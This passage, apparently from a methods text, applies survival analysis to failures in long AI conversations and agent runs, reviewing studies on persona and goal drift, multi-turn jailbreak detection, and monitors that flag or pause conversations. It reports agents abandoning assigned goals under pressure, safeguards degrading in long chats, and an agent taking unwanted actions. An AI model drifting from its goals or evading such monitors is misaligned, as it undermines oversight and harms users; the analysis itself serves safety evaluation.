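| Same probe at several depths | Sends an identical message after, say, 0, 5 and 20 turns | Something in the earlier turns matters |
| Neutral filler | Replaces the earlier turns with meaningless or harmless text of the same length | The content of the earlier turns matters, not only their length |
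| Shuffled order | Keeps the earlier turns but puts them in random order | The build-up matters |
| Branching | Saves a transcript at one turn and continues it many times, with or without one change | That change matters, given the same history |

The designs are most useful together. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to a fixed probe in 2% of new conversations, in 3% after 20 turns of filler, in 8% after 20 shuffled turns of a real conversation and in 12% after the same turns in their original order. Length would then account for about one percentage point of the increase, content for five and order for four.

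The researcher should send the probe to a copy of the conversation, because a probe sent in the conversation itself becomes part of the history for every later turn. A probe at turn 20 measures the hazard for that message only if the copied history contains no failure. But conversations that reach turn 20 without a failure come disproportionately from easy scenarios, so the model may seem to grow safer over the conversation. Histories written by the researcher avoid this selection but are less natural.

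### One coding session, probed at twelve depths

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used three of these designs to measure persona drift, a change in a model's usual manner as an assistant. They took a real programming session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and saved it at 12 points. In a copy of each saved session, they told the model to set the task aside and asked it an unrelated question, such as which programming language was its favourite. A judge scored the reply from 0 to 3, where 3 is the usual assistant manner, which avoids claiming personal preferences. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

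Of 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 points. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and indistinguishable from zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

The drift did not build up with length. When Ding and colleagues repeated the measurement with one main model on 57 sessions, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly. In the first 1,500 steps of the original session, some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compaction, the automatic summarising of a transcript that has grown too long, changed the gap by only 0.03 points on average over 169 occasions. This curve resembles the front-loaded model's, and a longer test would add little to a short one.

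In the controls, shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the replies about as much as the real history did, while filler without content did not. Gradual build-up and the particular project don't seem to matter, so the change in the model's manner probably comes from the general character of agentic coding work.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its shape. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed even about its direction, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. Ding and colleagues therefore rely more on measures that need no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases. In the comparison of 23 models, every model continued a transcript that Claude had written, so the comparison tests how readily a model picks up another model's manner. Naming a favourite programming language is also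 hardly misbehaviour. The practical problem they found was that, outside coding tasks, some models ignored an instruction to reply with a single bare command, and others wrote far longer answers.

A reminder of about 78 tokens, which restated that the model is an AI assistant and gave an example of the required format, restored scores to nearly the maximum. For other kinds of format instruction, a placebo exchange with the same structure worked just as well as the reminder, so the interruption itself may account for much of the recovery.

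Whether a study finds drift can depend on the probe it uses. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it produces a reply, and found that they moved away from the assistant persona most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations stayed stable. This need not contradict *ContextEcho*, since a model can remain steady while it writes code and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

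### The same task at different lengths

The cleanest way to test how length affects agents is to have them repeat one operation more times. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and the user's requests never become more demanding.

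All but the smallest of seven open-weight models were almost always right at the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That requires an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn, so the risk must have risen after the first turn. The longer transcript may not be the only cause, because the running total also tends to grow from two digits to three, which makes later additions slightly harder.

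In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models repeat an operation such as replacing letters in a string. With a constant hazard, the negative logarithm of the share of perfect answers would grow in proportion to the number of repetitions. It grew faster than that, and they rejected the hypothesis of independent errors for every model and task. But the model sees the whole string at the outset, so a long string may be harder from the first letter. The result shows that longer problems are disproportionately hard, but not necessarily that the risk rises as the model works through one.

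*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) split a long task into parts to see which part fails. The model had to recognise whether a record had appeared before, process the current record and keep a counter. In longer runs, it made more errors in recognising duplicates, but its processing stayed stable and it made no counting errors. The additional errors came from duplicates that had first appeared much earlier and from new records that the model mistook for old ones. For duplicates at the same distance from their first appearance, recognition did not get worse in longer runs. A single hazard for the whole task would have combined the rising risk of recognition errors with the flat risks of the other two parts.

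In the same experiments, adding a block of irrelevant text before each step made the counter fail in every run, although it had never failed without the text. Neutral filler can therefore cause failures itself, and a model that fails after 20 turns of filler might not fail after 20 turns of ordinary conversation. Restating the instructions does not reliably prevent late failures either. When the researchers repeated the rules before each step, the model made duplicate-recognition errors within 25 steps in every run. A list of the codes seen so far reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

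*Staying on Task* (2026) varied the amount of text in its synthetic tasks from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek's model scored highest at every length, but its accuracy fell from 91% to 55%. In a sorting task, the models' lists were in order much more often than they were correct, which suggests that the models could follow the instructions but lost track of the input.

More realistic work can show the opposite. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20 of the same subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so if its errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-part chains. It completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the end of a chain and the earlier parts it depends on, so some mistakes in the middle don't count. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to real competence. A chain's pass rate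 is not a survival curve, because an agent can fail a subtask and still pass the chain.

### Whether one mistake leads to the next

In the running-total task, accuracy fell as the conversation went on. To find out whether the length of the transcript or the mistakes in it caused the drop, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so length alone hardly hurt them. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a run of mistakes with more mistakes.

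Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or they may attend less to earlier answers, which their reasoning did not mention. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that do not reason first.

Self-conditioning has a limited effect on a first-failure curve, because a conversation still at risk has no earlier failures to raise its hazard. The hazard at turn 100 therefore corresponds to accuracy with an error-free history, which stayed nearly perfect for the largest models. Self-conditioning explains why a model that has failed once often keeps failing, but that pattern is visible only in a record of every reply. Lapses too small to count as failures, such as a partial concession to the user, can still raise the hazard before the first failure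 because they stay in the transcript.

Evidence from ordinary runs is weaker because mistakes do not occur at random. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such evidence, reports that a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. A hard bug could cause both failures without the first causing the second. The review gives more weight to a comparison of repeated runs by the same model on the same task. In those runs, a departure from the standard sequence of tool calls made a departure at the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely.

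Branching can also test whether a bad history causes models to drift from their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages pressed them to pursue other aims. The researchers saved a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal and let other models take over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had held to the goal in their own runs, mostly moved further from it when they inherited the drifted transcript. Reasoning models resisted drift better. The history came from a single run, and results varied widely between repetitions, so the experiment shows that a bad history can cause drift but not how often it will.

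An agent's history can also keep it from drifting. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found little drift when agents with strongly worded goals faced only pressure, and suggests this was because they kept repeating their first, correct responses. Agents drifted more when they had to return to their original goal after pursuing a different one. In that setting, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, even without added pressure.

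### Hazard regression

Experiments like these change one or two things at a time. When a set of transcripts differs in many ways at once, researchers can estimate how each feature relates to the risk with a hazard regression. The simplest version uses the table with one row for each conversation at each turn, adds a column for each feature and fits a logistic regression:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + β × x

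Here x is the feature, β is its effect, and α(t) is a separate constant for each turn, which lets the baseline risk take any shape. The odds of failing are h/(1 − h), and exp(β) is the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when x rises by one. An odds ratio of 8.65 raises a hazard of 1% to 8%, but a hazard of 30% only to 79%, so the odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when failures are rare. A feature that changes during the conversation, such as the number of tokens so far or the tone of the latest message, takes a new value in each row.

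The regression can't separate the effects of two things that always change together. If every simulated user becomes hostile at turn 13, α(13) includes both the effect of the hostility and the effect of the conversation's length. To separate them, the user has to become hostile at different turns in different conditions.

The Cox model, the standard method in medicine, multiplies the hazard instead of the odds:

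h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × x)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. To estimate β, the method calculates, for each failure, the probability that this conversation failed rather than another one at risk. Suppose six conversations are at risk, two with a hostile user and four with a friendly one, and hostility triples the hazard. The chance that the next failure is a particular hostile conversation is then 3 / (2 × 3 + 4 × 1), or 30%, against 10% for a particular friendly one. The baseline hazard multiplies every term, so it cancels out. The method chooses the β that makes the whole sequence of failures most probable.

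Cox designed the model for continuous time, in which two failures almost never happen at the same moment. When conversations last only eight rounds, hundreds can fail in the same round, and software then has to approximate the model's likelihood. This is a reason to prefer the logistic version for short conversations.

An accelerated failure time model describes the turn of failure directly:

ln T = μ + σ × ε, where μ = θ × z

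The term ε is random variation with a chosen distribution, σ sets its size, and z is a feature of the conversation. The acceleration factor is exp(θ). A factor of 0.5 means conversations with the feature fail in half the time, so a median of eight turns becomes four. This is easier to explain than a hazard ratio. But the basic model has a single μ for the whole conversation, so any feature that changes from turn to turn has to be reduced to one summary number.

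The logistic and Cox models assume that a feature has the same effect at every turn unless the researcher allows it to vary. In the Cox model this is called the proportional-hazards assumption, and researchers usually check it with Schoenfeld residuals. The residual for each failure is the feature's value in the conversation that failed minus its average among the conversations at risk at that turn, weighted by their estimated risk. If the residuals trend up or down over the turns, the effect is changing and a single hazard ratio is only an average.

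Regression also adjusts only for the features in the table. A feature's coefficient measures a causal effect if the researcher assigned that feature at random, but otherwise it may reflect some unrecorded difference between conversations. Even random assignment guarantees a fair comparison only at the first turn, because fragile conversations then fail and drop out faster under the harsher condition. The hazard ratio is therefore best reported with each group's cumulative failure rate.

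### What moved the hazard in the marshmallow test

Bogdanov and colleagues applied the logistic version to the marshmallow test. They varied four things: the agent's age, how much it was said to want the marshmallow, whether it saw what other agents had done, and whether questioning itself before acting was required or optional. This gave 64 combinations for each of the eight models. The regression gave the following odds ratios for eating the marshmallow at a given step.

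| Change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 8.65 |
| Senior instead of adult | 5.60 |
| No stated age instead of adult | 0.90 |
| Likes marshmallows instead of craving them | 0.45 |
| Neutral instead of craving | 0.26 |
| No stated feeling instead of craving | 0.24 |
| Must question itself instead of may | 1.10 |
| Alone instead of seeing other agents | 0.99 |

The persona in the prompt mattered far more than anything else. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, nearly every agent waited until the end. The headline failure rate of 17.6% is an average over the personas they chose, so a different selection would have given a different rate.

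Compulsory self-questioning had a reliable but tiny effect. Its odds ratio of 1.10 would raise the average hazard after the first step from about 0.7% to 0.77%. The effect of seeing other agents was indistinguishable from zero.

Because the experimenters assigned the conditions, these effects are causal. Their estimated sizes depend on a regression that assumes all models have the same baseline hazard curve, shifted up or down, and that each persona has the same odds ratio at all 20 steps. Neither assumption fits the data well. The models' hazard curves have different shapes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B the child and craving personas mainly enlarged the spike in the first two or three steps. The figure of 8.65 probably averages a larger effect at the start with a smaller one later.

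The agents also wrote down their reasoning before each action. Bogdanov and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash sort the last reasoning written before each failure into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with those of two human reviewers on a sample of 200. The four most common categories were impulse or craving (37.4%), weighing costs against benefits (34.4%), permission or duty (12.8%), and fatigue (10.6%).

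Impulse fell from 42.6% of the reasons agents gave for failing in the first six steps to 16.0% in the last six, when cost-benefit reasoning made up 42.4% and fatigue 19.7%. Bogdanov and colleagues think it more likely that the models reproduce how people write about self-control, or that the task supplies few grounds for fatigue until time has passed, than that agents grow tired of waiting. The agents that fail late may also differ from those that fail early. Child personas gave impulse as the reason in 53.8% of their failures and seniors in only 18.7%, and models differ about as much. If the impulsive agents eat early and leave the risk set, the reasons will shift even if no agent's reasoning changes. Comparing early and late reasons within each combination of model and persona would test this.

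Longer reasoning did not indicate reliability. Among agents that failed, the quarter that used words such as "because" and "however" most densely contradicted themselves in 1.89% of cases, compared with 0.43% for the quarter that used them least densely. The correlation is very weak, at 0.04, and the analysis left out the agents that succeeded, so it can't show whether reasoning helps an agent wait.

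The reasons also add to the doubts about the reported median of 17 steps to failure. Impulse accounts for 37.4% of all reasons, which is much closer to its early share than to its late one. Unless impulse was more common in the middle steps than in the first, at most about a fifth of failures can have come in the last six steps. A median of 17 would require half of them to come in the last three.

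The study's own figures suggest that the reported median is an average of the medians for its 512 combinations. A breakdown by social setting gives medians of 16.97 and 16.99 and labels them as means across combinations. The average would be about 17 if a completed run counts as 19 steps, nine tenths of the combinations have a median of 19, and the rest have a median of 0. The reported failure rate of 17.6% also seems to be an average across combinations, because 14,025 failures in 84,540 runs is 16.6%. Neither error affects the main findings, but the median should not be used as a typical time to failure.

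### Topic shifts in the time-to-inconsistency study

Li and colleagues fitted Cox models, accelerated failure time models and a random survival forest (a machine-learning method) to 36,951 turns from nine language models. Each conversation began with one of 700 questions from 39 subjects, followed by up to eight challenges from the user. The first wrong answer counted as failure. The features included subject, difficulty, language model and message length, but the study focused mainly on semantic drift, or how far the conversation moves in meaning.

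To measure drift, they used a program that turns each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The drift at a turn is the distance between the current user message and the previous one:

drift(t) = 1 − cos(e(t − 1), e(t))

where e(t) is the embedding of the message at turn t and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Accumulated drift is the sum of these distances up to turn t.

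Abrupt shifts were associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o, the Cox model gave a hazard ratio of about 4.7 and the accelerated failure time model gave an acceleration factor of about 0.15, meaning that conversations with more drift failed much sooner. This feature failed the proportional hazards test (p = 0.03), so 4.7 is an average of an effect that changed across rounds.

It is doubtful that these shifts are changes of topic, though. The challenges come from eight fixed templates, such as "Are you sure?" and "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." Only two templates vary, by inserting a wrong answer, and all eight stay on the original question. The distance between two consecutive messages therefore mostly depends on which templates they use. If the templates that differ most from the rest are also the most persuasive, for example those that propose a specific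 wrong answer, drift will appear to raise the risk even if the change itself does no harm. The regression has no column for the template, so it can't separate the two effects. They could be separated by adding that column, or by sending the same message after a similar message in some conversations and a dissimilar one in others.

### Whether accumulated drift protects

More surprisingly, Li and colleagues claim that accumulated drift makes failure less likely. They report hazard ratios below 1 and acceleration factors of 1.4 to 2.6, and conclude that models adapt as a conversation gradually shifts. They take the agreement between the Cox model and the accelerated failure time model as evidence that the effect is not a statistical artefact.

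The agreement is weak evidence, because a conversation's total drift can grow only while the conversation lasts. Suppose that drift has no effect on failure, that every message from round 2 onwards adds 0.3 to the total, and that the hazard is 20% at each of eight rounds. A conversation that fails at round 2 has a total of 0.3, and one that lasts to round 8 has 2.1. If we call a total of at least 1.2 high drift, the median time to failure is round 2 in the low-drift group and round 8 in the high-drift group. The medians differ because no conversation reaches a total of 1.2 before round 5, so the high-drift group includes only conversations that survived the first four rounds.

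Medical statisticians call this immortal time bias. The classic example is a study in which patients who receive a heart transplant seem to live longer than those who don't, partly because recipients have to survive the waiting list and anyone who dies while waiting counts as untreated.

Whether the bias affects a model depends on how the researcher adds up the drift. In the Cox model, Li and colleagues used a running total, updated at every round. That is the right approach because the model compares conversations only with others that have reached the same round. In the example above, all conversations at risk in any round would have the same total, so the regression would show no effect. In the accelerated failure time model, they used one summary for each conversation. If the summary covers only the rounds before failure, it largely reflects how long the conversation lasted. If it covers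 all eight messages, it includes messages sent after the failure, which cannot have influenced it. Li and colleagues don't state which they used, but 36,951 is not a multiple of eight, so at least some conversations contribute fewer than eight rounds.

The prediction scores suggest the same problem. Li and colleagues tested each model on held-out conversations with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of survival and what happened, where 0 is perfect. The log-normal version of the accelerated failure time model scored 0.256 at round 5 and 0.000 at round 8. The wording of messages and the subject of a question could not plausibly predict the last round perfectly. Either the summaries reveal how long each conversation lasted, or the scoring treated every conversation as over by round 8. In both cases, the model's better average score over the rounds (0.18, against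 0.34 for the Cox model) is little evidence of which one describes failures better.

The running total in the Cox model avoids immortal time bias but not selection bias. Suppose half the questions are fragile. The AI model fails on 50% of fragile questions after an abrupt message and 10% after a mild one, and it fails on 5% of sturdy questions after either. Half of the conversations open with an abrupt message and half with a mild one, and then all of them receive an abrupt second message. Among conversations that have not yet failed, the second message causes a failure in 20.5% of those that began abruptly and 26.9% of those that began mildly. The ratio is 0.76, so past drift looks protective, but only because the abrupt first message removed more of the fragile questions. The first message had no effect on how the AI model handled the second.

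The study also describes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, against at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations. Taken literally, this contradicts the claim that accumulated drift lowers risk, and it is the opposite of what immortal time bias would produce if drift were totaled over the whole conversation. But the same two figures appear in the study's table of risk groups predicted by the baseline Cox model, so the text may have mislabeled groups that come from the model's overall prediction, which depends on much more than drift. Without knowing which groups the figures describe, a reader can't use them as evidence that drift raises or lowers risk.

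Other totals have the same problem as drift. The numbers of apologies, tokens and tool calls all grow the longer a conversation survives, so grouping conversations by any such total will make it look protective. In agent tests, the bias can be in the opposite direction. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) measured task length by a reference solution because a failing agent may repeat actions until it hits the step limit, while a successful one stops early. Grouping runs by the number of actions taken would make long tasks look harder than they are.

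A landmark analysis is a simple way to remove immortal time bias. The researcher picks a round, say the fourth, keeps only the conversations that have not failed by the end of it, adds up the drift in each one so far, and tracks failures from round 5 onward. Every conversation then has the same number of rounds to accumulate drift. The method doesn't remove selection bias, because conversations that survived more drift may be on easier questions.

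Branching can remove both. For every question, a researcher could write two versions of the first four rounds, with the same correct replies from the model but user messages that vary a lot in one version and little in the other. The researcher would then continue each version many times with the same fifth message. No conversation would be excluded because of an earlier failure, and each question would appear equally often in both versions. If the model still failed less often after the more varied history, accumulated drift would really protect it.

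## Warning during a conversation and predicting longer ones

A developer can use a survival curve to forecast failures without knowing what causes them. During a conversation, a forecast might come early enough to prevent harm. Across a whole product, the developer can estimate how many of next month's conversations will fail, including those longer than any tested.

The hazard covers only the next turn, which may leave no time to act. A more useful quantity for a warning is the chance of a failure within the next k turns, given that none has happened up to turn t:

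Pr(T ≤ t + k, given that T > t) = 1 − S(t + k)/S(t)

This is the block hazard calculated earlier for SPINE, except that the block can start at any turn. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra's block hazard on false beliefs is 27% over turns 6 to 10, so a conversation that has gone five turns without failing has a 27% chance of failing in the next five.

A pooled curve gives the same 27% to every conversation that has reached turn 5, so it can't show which ones need attention. A monitor has to predict a separate curve for each conversation from what has happened in it so far.

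### A monitor built on a survival model

Li and colleagues turned one of their accelerated failure time models into such a monitor. At each round, it uses the model's features, including semantic drift, to calculate the chance of a first wrong answer in the next two rounds. It raises an alert when that chance passes a threshold, chosen on training data to balance missed failures against false alerts. They compared it with a simpler monitor that raises an alert when semantic drift alone passes a threshold. The test used 140 conversations of up to eight rounds, of which 88 failed and 52 did not.

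| | Survival-model monitor | Drift threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerted before failure, of the 88 that failed | 76% | 62% |
| Alerted, of the 52 that held | 19% | 32% |
| Average round of first alert, failing conversations | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Alerts per conversation that held | 0.5 | 1.2 |

In the failing conversations that the survival-model monitor caught, the first alert came a median of two rounds before the wrong answer. About 87% of the conversations it flagged went on to fail, compared with 63% of all test conversations. The conversations that did not fail lasted longer, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alert.

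However, the sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from 66% to 84% for the failures caught and from 11% to 32% for the false alerts. The sample is also smaller than expected. Li and colleagues held out a fifth of their conversations for testing, which should be more than 800 given the 36,951 turns in their data. The sample size of 140 may come from taking a fifth of their 700 questions instead.

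Li and colleagues don't state which rounds their drift summaries cover. If the summaries in the test included later rounds, the monitor used information that a live system would not have.

Part of the monitor's predictive skill may come from the round number alone. Suppose the predicted survival curve is Weibull with a scale of 8 rounds and a shape of 1.5, so the hazard rises. The chance of failing in the next two rounds is 17% after round 1, 23% after round 3 and 26% after round 4. A monitor with a 25% threshold would alert after round 4 in every such conversation, whatever the user wrote. Comparing the monitor with an alarm that depends only on the round number would show how much the other features add.

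Li and colleagues ran the monitor only on past transcripts, so nobody acted on its alerts. The results show that some failures are predictable but not that a warning can prevent them. To test whether warnings help, a developer could respond to a random half of the alerts, for example by restating the instructions or switching to another model, and compare the later failure rates of the two halves.

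### When failures are rare

The 87% depends on a test in which most conversations fail. If p is the share of conversations that would fail, the share of alerted conversations that fail is

0.76 × p / (0.76 × p + 0.19 × (1 − p))

The table applies this formula to 10,000 conversations, keeping the monitor's two alert rates fixed.

| Conversations that fail | Conversations alerted | Of these, failing | Share that fail |
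|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (as in the test) | 5,480 | 4,780 | 87% |
| 10% | 2,470 | 760 | 31% |
| 1% | 1,960 | 76 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1,910 | 8 | 0.4% |

At a 1% failure rate, the monitor flags about 25 sound conversations for every failing one it flags, and it misses 24% of failures. The false-alert rate would have to drop from 19% to about 0.8% for half of the flagged conversations to be failing ones.

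Harmful failures probably occur in fewer than 1% of real chats. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Only some of the replies in those conversations will be bad. The post compares detecting these conversations to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

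The two alert rates would also change outside the test. Users in the study challenged the model in every round, and a monitor tuned on such conversations might raise fewer false alerts when users are friendly. But longer conversations would give it more chances to raise them. A false-alert rate of 19% over eight rounds is about 2.6% per round, and at that rate 73% of sound 50-turn conversations would trigger at least one alert.

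A first filter that takes little compute can make the monitor more useful. Suppose a simple classifier picks out 500 of the 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the 100 that will fail, and the monitor runs only on those 500. With the same alert rates, the monitor would flag 61 conversations that will fail and 80 that will not. This means 43% of its alerts would be correct instead of 4%, but the two together would miss 39 failures instead of the 24 that the monitor misses alone.

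Alerts need to be more accurate when they interrupt someone's work than when they switch the user to a safer model, because a mistaken switch is less disruptive. OpenAI reports making such switches in sensitive conversations. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole run, can pause the session and lets the user decide whether to continue. The company deliberately made the first version conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

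### How much warning an alert gives

Studies measure lead time, the gap between the alert and the failure, in different ways. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, tested a detector for jailbreaks that build up over several turns. For each attack they calculate

lead = turn of the first harmful reply − turn of the first alarm

A reply counts as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flag it. On three benchmarks, the detector's average lead was 1.06 to 1.20 turns, and it raised false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five existing classifiers that judge each turn separately had average leads of −0.07 to −0.89 turns, so on average their first alarm came too late. All the tests used one target model, Qwen2.5-7B.

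These leads are not directly comparable with the longer median lead of two rounds that Li and colleagues report, because the two methods assess risk at different points in a turn. Li and colleagues' monitor calculates the risk once the current answer is known to be correct, so a lead of two rounds leaves two more replies, the second of which is the failure. The *SafeDream* detector reads the user's message before the model replies, so a lead of one turn also leaves two replies, and a lead of zero is still early enough to block the harmful one.

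The averages also cover different conversations. Li and colleagues take the median over the failures their monitor caught, which leaves out about a quarter of all failures. Yan and colleagues define their average over all attacks, but their formula gives no lead for an attack that never triggers an alarm. Their detector missed 11% of attacks on the main benchmark.

The definition of failure matters even more. If a reply counts as harmful when any one classifier flags it, the detector's average lead on the main benchmark falls from 1.11 turns to −1.53. If all three must flag it, the lead rises to 1.54. Yan and colleagues point out that their detector has the longest lead under all three definitions. But changing the definition moves the failure turn by the same amount for every detector, so the gap between two detectors tested on the same attacks doesn't change. Their detector leads the next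 best by about 0.7 turns in all three cases because it raises its alarm about 0.7 turns earlier.

Raising more alarms can also lengthen the lead, and an alarm on every opening message would give the longest lead possible. When Yan and colleagues removed the step that accumulates evidence over turns, the average lead rose from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, but false alarms rose from 7.9% to 13.8%.

A clearer measure is the share of all failing conversations that get at least a given number of turns of warning, along with the false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues' monitor caught about 67 of the 88 failures, with a median lead of two rounds, so at least 34 of the 88 (39%) came with two or more rounds of warning.

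### Failures in conversations of real length

A developer can predict how many conversations will fail in use with the earlier sum, which weights the failures at each turn by the share of conversations long enough to reach it. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% at every turn, 95% of conversations last 5 turns and 5% last 50. A 5-turn conversation then has a 0.5% chance of failing, and a 50-turn conversation has a 4.9% chance.

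| Per 10,000 conversations | Conversations | Turns | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns long | 9,500 | 47,500 | 47 |
| 50 turns long | 500 | 25,000 | 24 |
| Total | 10,000 | 72,500 | 72 |

The long conversations are 5% of the total but account for about a third of the failures, because they contain about a third of the turns. When the hazard is low and constant, failures are spread almost evenly over turns, so the developer can estimate the failure rate by multiplying the hazard by the average conversation length. Here the average is 7.25 turns and the hazard is 0.1% per turn, which gives an estimate of 0.73%, close to the exact 0.72%.

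An average isn't enough if the hazard changes. Suppose it stays at 0.1% for the first 20 turns, then rises to 0.5%. The short conversations are unaffected, but 15.7% of the long ones now fail. They account for 78 of the 126 failures, or 62%. A test that stopped at turn 20 would give the same result whether the hazard rose or stayed at 0.1%.

Public figures on conversation length are usually only averages. The sessions with the voice assistant for older adults averaged about ten replies each, but that doesn't show how many ran to 50. OpenAI's estimates of how often crises appear in ChatGPT count users and messages, not turns per conversation. Developers can count turns in their own logs, but they should sample whole conversations, because a random sample of messages overrepresents long ones. In the example, 34% of messages come from the 5% of conversations that are long. The calculation also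 assumes that users don't leave because of bad replies.

If no curve is available, a measured failure rate per reply can serve as a constant hazard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a pilot in which the new model rewrote the last reply in conversations representative of its predecessor's traffic. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would not break its harassment policy, before other safeguards. That is about one violation in 2,100 replies. If the hazard were constant at that rate, 0.23% of 5-turn conversations and 2.3% of 50-turn ones would contain a violation. These figures are too high if the violations cluster in a few conversations, as they probably do when some users ask for abusive text. The 50-turn figure is too low if the risk rises with length.

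The method also can't show whether the new model's own earlier replies lead it astray, because the predecessor wrote all of them.

### What a test without failures can rule out

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. Suppose 100 independent conversations of 20 turns all pass. The hazard is probably low, but it need not be zero. If it is constant, the chance of getting through all 2,000 turns is (1 − h)^2000. The usual 95% upper bound is the hazard at which this chance is 5%:

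h = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.15% per turn

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of turns observed.

A hazard of 0.15% per turn gives a failure rate of 1 − 0.9985^200, or about 26%, over 200 turns. A model could therefore pass every conversation in a 20-turn test and still fail in a quarter of 200-turn conversations. The developer would need about 580 conversations of 20 turns without a failure to lower the bound at turn 200 to 5%, and nearly 3,000 to lower it to 1%.

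The bound also holds if the hazard falls, since later turns are then safer than the ones tested. It therefore holds for a mixture of risky and safe conversations, each with a constant hazard, because the pooled hazard falls.

The prediction for longer conversations is unreliable if the hazard rises, because all 2,000 turns in the test come from the first 20 turns of a conversation. Suppose the hazard grows in proportion to the turn number. At the steepest rate of growth that still has a 5% chance of passing the test, the hazard is about 0.3% at turn 20 and 2.9% at turn 200, and 94% of conversations would fail by turn 200. The test also cannot detect a failure that happens only after turn 20, for example because the context window fills up at turn 60. More 20-turn conversations would make the estimate for turns 1 to 20 more precise but would not measure the later turns.

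Running longer conversations removes the need to assume a shape for the hazard. If ten conversations of 200 turns all pass, the 95% bound on the failure rate by turn 200 is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), which is again 26%. This test has the same 2,000 turns as 100 conversations of 20 turns, but if all turns are equally long, the model has to process almost ten times as much text.

In limited internal use, an OpenAI agent trained for long tasks took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company concluded that tests should be as long as real runs. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Such forgetting would raise the hazard late in a run. But OpenAI's account does not include failure rates by step, so longer runs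 may also have failed more often because they contained more steps.

### What OpenAI has published about long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. It gave the example of a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. Degradation would imply a rising hazard, but the post offered no measurements, and the example alone would also fit a constant hazard.

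Two months later, OpenAI reported a new test that used difficult long conversations. These were based on real scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models maintained "over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. According to a chart caption, the updated GPT-5 was safer when users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and its safety held up better as conversations grew long. This is the closest OpenAI's posts come to a failure curve, but the text doesn't give the failure rate at any turn or the lengths of the conversations.

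OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes difficult tests that start late in a conversation. The model under test typically receives a very long conversation in which older models gave bad replies, and it writes the next reply. These tests are useful for measuring whether a model recovers from a bad history, but they don't measure the hazard of a first failure.

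The same document reports early measurements from live use, which have wide error bars because bad replies are so rare.

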